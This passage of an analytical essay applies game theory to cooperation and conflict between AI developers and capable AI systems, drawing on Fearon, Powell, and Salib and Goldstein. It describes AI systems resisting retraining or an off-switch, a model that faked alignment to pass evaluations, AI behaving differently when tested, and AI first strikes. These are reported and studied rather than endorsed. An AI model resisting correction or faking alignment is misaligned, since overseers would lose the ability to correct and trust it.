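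In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play a stag hunt and several other games with either a person or an AI system. Overall, people expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated less with it and were more willing to exploit it.

This finding is more worrying for a prisoner's dilemma than for a stag hunt, where even a completely selfish player has no reason to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate.

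Caring less about machines could still matter when people are unsure what their partner will do. In the running example, the cutoff for cooperating falls from 3/4 to 3/8 if a player values their partner's payoff as much as their own. Suppose someone cares this much about people but not at all about AI systems, and thinks either partner is 60 percent likely to cooperate. They should cooperate with the person and defect against the AI, although they trust both equally. Researchers who recorded only the moves could easily mistake this for distrust.

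In a 2025 follow-up, Karpus and colleagues found that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, while people in Japan treated the two about the same.

Some people expect language models to be good partners. In a 2025 experiment, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had people play a guessing game in which the winner comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess. People guessed lower against language models, as they should if they expect opponents to reason well. Some of those who guessed zero also said they expected the models to be cooperative. This game was not a stag hunt, where a player who expects a model to reason well still can't tell which choice it will make, because a good reasoner might choose either equilibrium.

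The people in these experiments could lose only a little money or a few points. They could not retrain their partners or shut them down, and their partners could not harm them afterwards. None of these studies pairs a capable AI system with the developer that built it.

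## Which results carry over to developers and AI

A stag hunt may not be very dangerous for two players who can talk. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better equilibrium if coordination were their only problem. Experiments partly support him, since students who kept the same partner usually did well even without messages. But those students could recover from a bad round, their payoffs stayed the same, and neither could rewrite the other's preferences. Developers and capable AI systems may have none of these advantages.

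The theories of equilibrium selection rest on similar assumptions. Few of the theorists were writing about AI, so most of the applications below are inferences from their models, illustrated with made-up numbers. Where an argument about AI comes from a published source, the report names the author.

### Copies that fail together

In the running example with 100 players, ending cooperation took 25 mistakes and restoring it took 75, but that difference is decisive only if the mistakes are independent. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so a faulty update or a newly discovered way to manipulate the model could change all the copies at once.

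The effect depends on how many of the players are copies. If 30 of the 100 players are copies, one fault that switches them all to defending is enough to end cooperation. But if everyone is defending and a fault makes the 30 copies cooperate, restoring cooperation still takes 45 more mistakes. With 25 to 74 copies, a single fault can end cooperation but can't restore it, so joint defence keeps its advantage and cooperation may collapse much sooner.

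With 75 or more copies, a single fault can move the population in either direction, so the outcome depends on which kind of fault is more common. If a fault that ends cooperation occurs once in 1,000 periods and one that restores it occurs once in 250, the population will cooperate about 80 percent of the time, even though joint defence is risk-dominant. Developers have some control over this, because if they gave each update to 20 copies first and watched the results, a bad update would not be enough to end cooperation.

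Shared weights may also help copies cooperate with each other. An AI facing an exact copy of itself might reason that the copy will do whatever it does, so it is choosing between a payoff of 4 for joint cooperation and 3 for joint defence. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to treat a choice as evidence of something it can't cause. In practice, copies don't always choose the same move. When Cobben and colleagues had each model advise both parties in a stag hunt, some models often recommended different moves. Reasoning about copies also gives an AI no reason to expect cooperation from its developer, who is not a copy of it.

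### Conflicts that end the game

In the population models, cooperation can collapse and later return, so theorists ask what share of the time a population spends cooperating. If cooperation lasts 1,000 years on average and conflict lasts ten, the population cooperates 99 percent of the time. But if the first conflict destroys one side, cooperation can't return, so the relevant measure is the chance of a breakdown each year.

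A 1 percent chance of breakdown each year adds up to a 63 percent chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 0.1 percent chance adds up to about 10 percent. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance that a breakdown ever happens is only about 19 percent, so a high risk that falls quickly can be safer in the long run than a small risk that never goes away.

Repeated dealings also offer less protection if a betrayed player can't respond. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Tit for tat can't keep the peace between them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

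The earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.9 chance of another round, a player needed to be only 6 percent sure that the other would cooperate, because trusting the wrong partner lost the player just 1. Suppose instead that a betrayed cooperator gets 0 in every later round, while the betrayer gets 1. The expected loss from trusting the wrong partner rises to 10, and the player must be 38 percent sure. As the expected number of rounds grows, this threshold falls towards 1/3, rather than towards 0 as in the original game.

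Peace is still an equilibrium in this version because the betrayer loses the benefits of future cooperation, which the gunslingers don't have. An AI that still needed people would therefore have a reason not to betray them, even if they could never retaliate.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that a defeated side could retaliate through an automatic system that cripples the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might do great harm to AI systems but only modest harm to people. They compare it to Cold War nuclear forces that could strike back after a surprise attack. But such a system could go off by accident, and an AI that feared this might have another reason to attack first.

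A conflict is also easier to recover from if both sides limit it. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a separate stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better by limiting the war only if the probability that the other side will limit it is above 1/2. Neither equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant, and the players need something else to coordinate on.

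Human enemies have often relied on what Schelling called focal points to agree on limits, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and other weapons. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for its enemy to spare, which would make such agreement harder. He suggests that giving AI systems physical territory might help.

In some forms of joint defence, developers just keep an AI under tight restrictions and the AI withholds its help. Both sides can still try cooperating later, so the results about recovery carry over much better to this kind of failure than to a decisive attack.

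### Power that shifts

Payoff dominance and risk dominance compare equilibria in a game with fixed payoffs, but an AI's payoffs are likely to change as it becomes more capable. Goldstein expects this because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may learn to improve themselves.

In the earlier example of deep economic dependence, the AI got 4000 from peace and 3000 from attacking peaceful humans, which gave it a cutoff of 1/3. If growing strength adds 200 a year to its payoff from attacking them, its cutoff after four years is 0.71. Peace is still risk-dominant then, because the humans' cutoff is only 0.2. A year later, attacking peaceful humans yields as much as peace. After that, the AI would do better to attack even if it were certain that humans would stay peaceful.

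A side that expects its opponent to become stronger may attack while it still has the advantage. Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 each year, and each side values the same share a year later at 95 percent as much. The AI has a 10 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 50 percent chance in any later year. War permanently destroys 20 percent of the resources.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year, which is worth 14.4 in total. If they wait, the AI can leave them everything this year, but from next year it can insist on the 0.4 it would expect from a war. Humans would get 1 this year and 0.6 a year afterwards, worth 12.4 in total, so they do better to attack now.

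Both sides in this example understand each other's intentions correctly. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. Reassurance doesn't help, because the AI can't commit to giving up its future bargaining power. Humans are therefore not in a stag hunt, since they do better by attacking even if the AI is sure to stay peaceful.

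Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when this happens. Let p be the rising side's chance of winning now, Δ the increase it expects and d the share of resources that war destroys. Fighting now gives the declining side (1 − p)(1 − d) a year, while peace after the shift gives it at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If both sides are very patient, the declining side attacks if

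Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys 20 percent of the resources, the AI's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points for an attack to be worthwhile. If war destroys half, no rise is large enough.

Slower growth makes peace easier when the sides are less patient. If the AI's chance of winning took ten years to rise from 10 to 50 percent, and the AI left humans everything until then, peace would be worth 15.2 to humans, more than the 14.4 they would get from fighting now. Goldstein similarly worries most about sudden jumps in capability. He adds that the rising side may foresee an attack and strike first.

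An advantage from striking first can have the same effect even if neither side is growing. Powell explains that waiting gives the other side a chance to use this advantage, which amounts to a shift in power. In the earlier example of surprise attacks, his condition gives the same 62.5 percent limit on the attacker's chance of winning.

Salib and Goldstein call the danger from a rising power a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the growth of Athens for its war with Sparta. They argue that trade avoids the trap because it creates wealth instead of transferring it. Trade does help. If it made peaceful resources worth 1.5 a year instead of 1, the AI's chance of winning would have to rise by 87.5 percentage points before humans gained by attacking. But if the AI no longer needed trade once it became stronger, the threshold would fall back to 25 points.

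The rising side may have reason to limit its own growth. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. An AI might accept a cap on its capabilities for the same reason, and Goldstein proposes such caps. But he warns that an agreement to install an off-switch or restrict self-improvement would itself shift power. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939. It refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to demand more.

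Several small concessions may be safer than one large one. Powell's analysis suggests that a concession makes war certain only if it causes a large enough jump in one side's chance of winning. With 20 percent of resources at risk, the jump would have to be at least 25 percentage points. An AI might therefore accept several limited controls, each followed by some benefit, even if it would fight to avoid a complete off-switch.

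### Retraining the other player

Equilibrium selection usually takes the players' preferences as given. Developers can try to change an AI's preferences by training it, an option rival states don't have. If they make an AI that accepts correction, joint attack is no longer an equilibrium. But Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack in their model, and they cite evaluations in which existing AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals.

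Retraining can therefore remove the conflict or start it. It is safest when the AI is too weak to resist or doesn't mind having its goals changed, and most dangerous when the AI is strong enough to resist and expects the developer to try retraining it. With the running example's payoffs, an AI of the second kind that treats retraining as a refusal to cooperate should defend if it thinks the chance of being retrained is above 25 percent. A developer that routinely retrained its models would give this AI no reason to cooperate.

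The developer also has to know whether the retraining worked. Suppose an AI is 60 percent likely to be cooperative already, and retraining succeeds in 90 percent of the cases where it is not. After retraining, the developer can be 96 percent sure that the AI is cooperative. That is above the running example's cutoff of 75 percent, but below the 99 percent that a developer needs if it would lose 96 by cooperating alone.

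A second round of retraining would raise the figure to 99.6 percent if its failures were independent of those in the first. They might not be, because an AI that kept its old goals by pretending to change could pretend again. Salib and Goldstein describe a study in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations.

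### Reading the other side's program

The global games argument works best when both sides are uncertain in similar ways. Developers can examine an AI's weights, test it and run copies of it. The AI may know a lot about its developer from public information, but it can't run a copy of the company to see what the company will do.

If both sides could read each other perfectly, cooperation would be much easier. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. A cooperative program might be:

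```
If the other program will cooperate with this one, cooperate.
Otherwise, defend.
```

It is hard for a program to predict what another program will do when the other is also trying to predict it. An early solution was to cooperate only with an exact copy. This works even in the prisoner's dilemma, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code would make the other defect.

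Later programs cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows why such a proof can exist even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's. Roughly, if a system can prove that "a proof of joint cooperation would lead to joint cooperation", then it can also prove joint cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs.

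Such a program would remove the risk from the running example. Against a program that always defends, it also defends and gets 3, the same as if it always defended. Against another program of its own kind, it gets 4. Any chance of meeting one therefore makes it the better choice, so the cutoff is 0. Joint defence is still an equilibrium, but a player who expects it loses nothing by switching to the conditional program.

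Reading errors weaken this protection. Suppose each program reads the other correctly with probability r, independently of the other's errors. Against a program that always defends, the conditional program wrongly cooperates with probability 1 − r and loses 3(1 − r) on average. Against another conditional program, it cooperates with probability r and then gets 4r on average instead of 3, so its average gain is r(4r − 3). The table shows the resulting cutoffs, along with those for two players who would each lose 96 by cooperating alone.

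| Reading accuracy | Cutoff when cooperating alone pays 0 | Cutoff when cooperating alone pays −96 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 99.5% | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.16 | None |
| 88% | 0.44 | None |
| 80% | 0.79 | None |

Conditional cooperation is an equilibrium only if the reading accuracy is at least the game's ordinary cutoff, which is 75 percent in the middle column and 99 percent in the last. At 80 percent accuracy, inspection is worse than no inspection in the running example, because each player must also worry that the other will misread them.

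Language models can already read simple programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the programs were short and written by people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast such code with the weights of a neural network, which are much harder to interpret.

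Running a program can be easier than interpreting it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting action. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating. If the small probability is 5 percent, the program loses only 0.15 on average in the running example against an opponent that always defects, and its cutoff is about 0.13.

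Developers do something similar when they test a copy of an AI in a realistic situation. The test fails if the AI can tell it is being tested and behaves differently.

Partial information can still help players cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues let programs receive incomplete information about their opponents. With no information, the players simply played the original game. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation could last in equilibrium and how much emerged as more successful programs spread.

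One-sided inspection can be enough for cooperation if both sides are known to have a stag hunter's preferences. Suppose a developer can reliably tell whether an AI will cooperate, and the AI knows this. The AI can expect the developer to match its move, so it should cooperate, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. This is like a stag hunt in which one player moves first and the other sees the move.

But inspecting the AI gives the AI no information about the developer's preferences. A developer that would gain by replacing a peaceful AI could use the inspection to confirm that attacking was safe. In the running example, an AI would therefore have to be at least 75 percent sure that the developer preferred to leave a peaceful AI alone. Better inspection of the AI would not increase its confidence in this.

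Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a general right to privacy, since it would make it harder for people to estimate the systems' capabilities and avoid a war caused by miscalculation. They also suggest granting AI systems contract and property rights before those systems are able to attack. Humans would then have visibly made the first move, but this would be less reassuring than a program that an AI could read, because people could later repeal the law granting these rights.

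### More than two players

With rival developers and several AI systems, one attacker may be enough to start a conflict. A developer can promise not to attack its own AI, but it usually can't promise that its competitors or its government won't.

Goldstein describes several forms the AI side could take, including one powerful system, a swarm of identical systems, and a union or government of different ones. He argues that which form it takes matters less than the structure of the game. That may be true when each side can bargain and act as a group. But if a side's members decide separately, their number and similarity can change the outcome.

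In the earlier example with ten AI systems, humans needed at least a 20 percent chance that all ten would be peaceful before cooperating. If each is 80 percent likely to be peaceful and they decide independently, that chance is only 11 percent, so humans should defend. If all ten are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 80 percent, so humans should cooperate. Similarity can therefore make a group of AI systems easier to trust, even though it also lets one fault spread to every copy.

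A group of different systems could also police its own members. Goldstein imagines AI systems jointly paying for a police force to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AIs. If this force could stop a single system from attacking, humans would have fewer separate decisions to worry about. But the same organisation would make the AI side stronger in a war. Salib and Goldstein see a similar danger in letting AI systems copy themselves without oversight, because the systems could soon greatly outnumber people.

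The human side can fail to keep the peace even when peace is better for people as a whole. Powell shows how this can happen when a country's ruling group expects war to help it stay in power. The same could be true of a company or government that controls how humans deal with an AI. Suppose it gets 90 percent of the human side's resources if it stays in charge and 10 percent if it doesn't. Its chance of staying in charge is 50 percent in peacetime and 90 percent if it wins a war against the AI.

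If humans have an 80 percent chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the resources, the group can expect about 52 percent of the original total from fighting. In peacetime it can expect only half of whatever humans receive, so it would choose war even if the AI offered humans everything. Reassuring the group about the AI's intentions would not change its choice, but changing who decides or making the group's position less dependent on victory might.

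Cooperation between a developer and its AI could add to the risk of pre-emptive war between rival states by making the developer's country stronger more quickly. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that private information and, above all, the inability to make binding commitments make this risk significant. The agreement between developer and AI might therefore need to include limits that other states could check.
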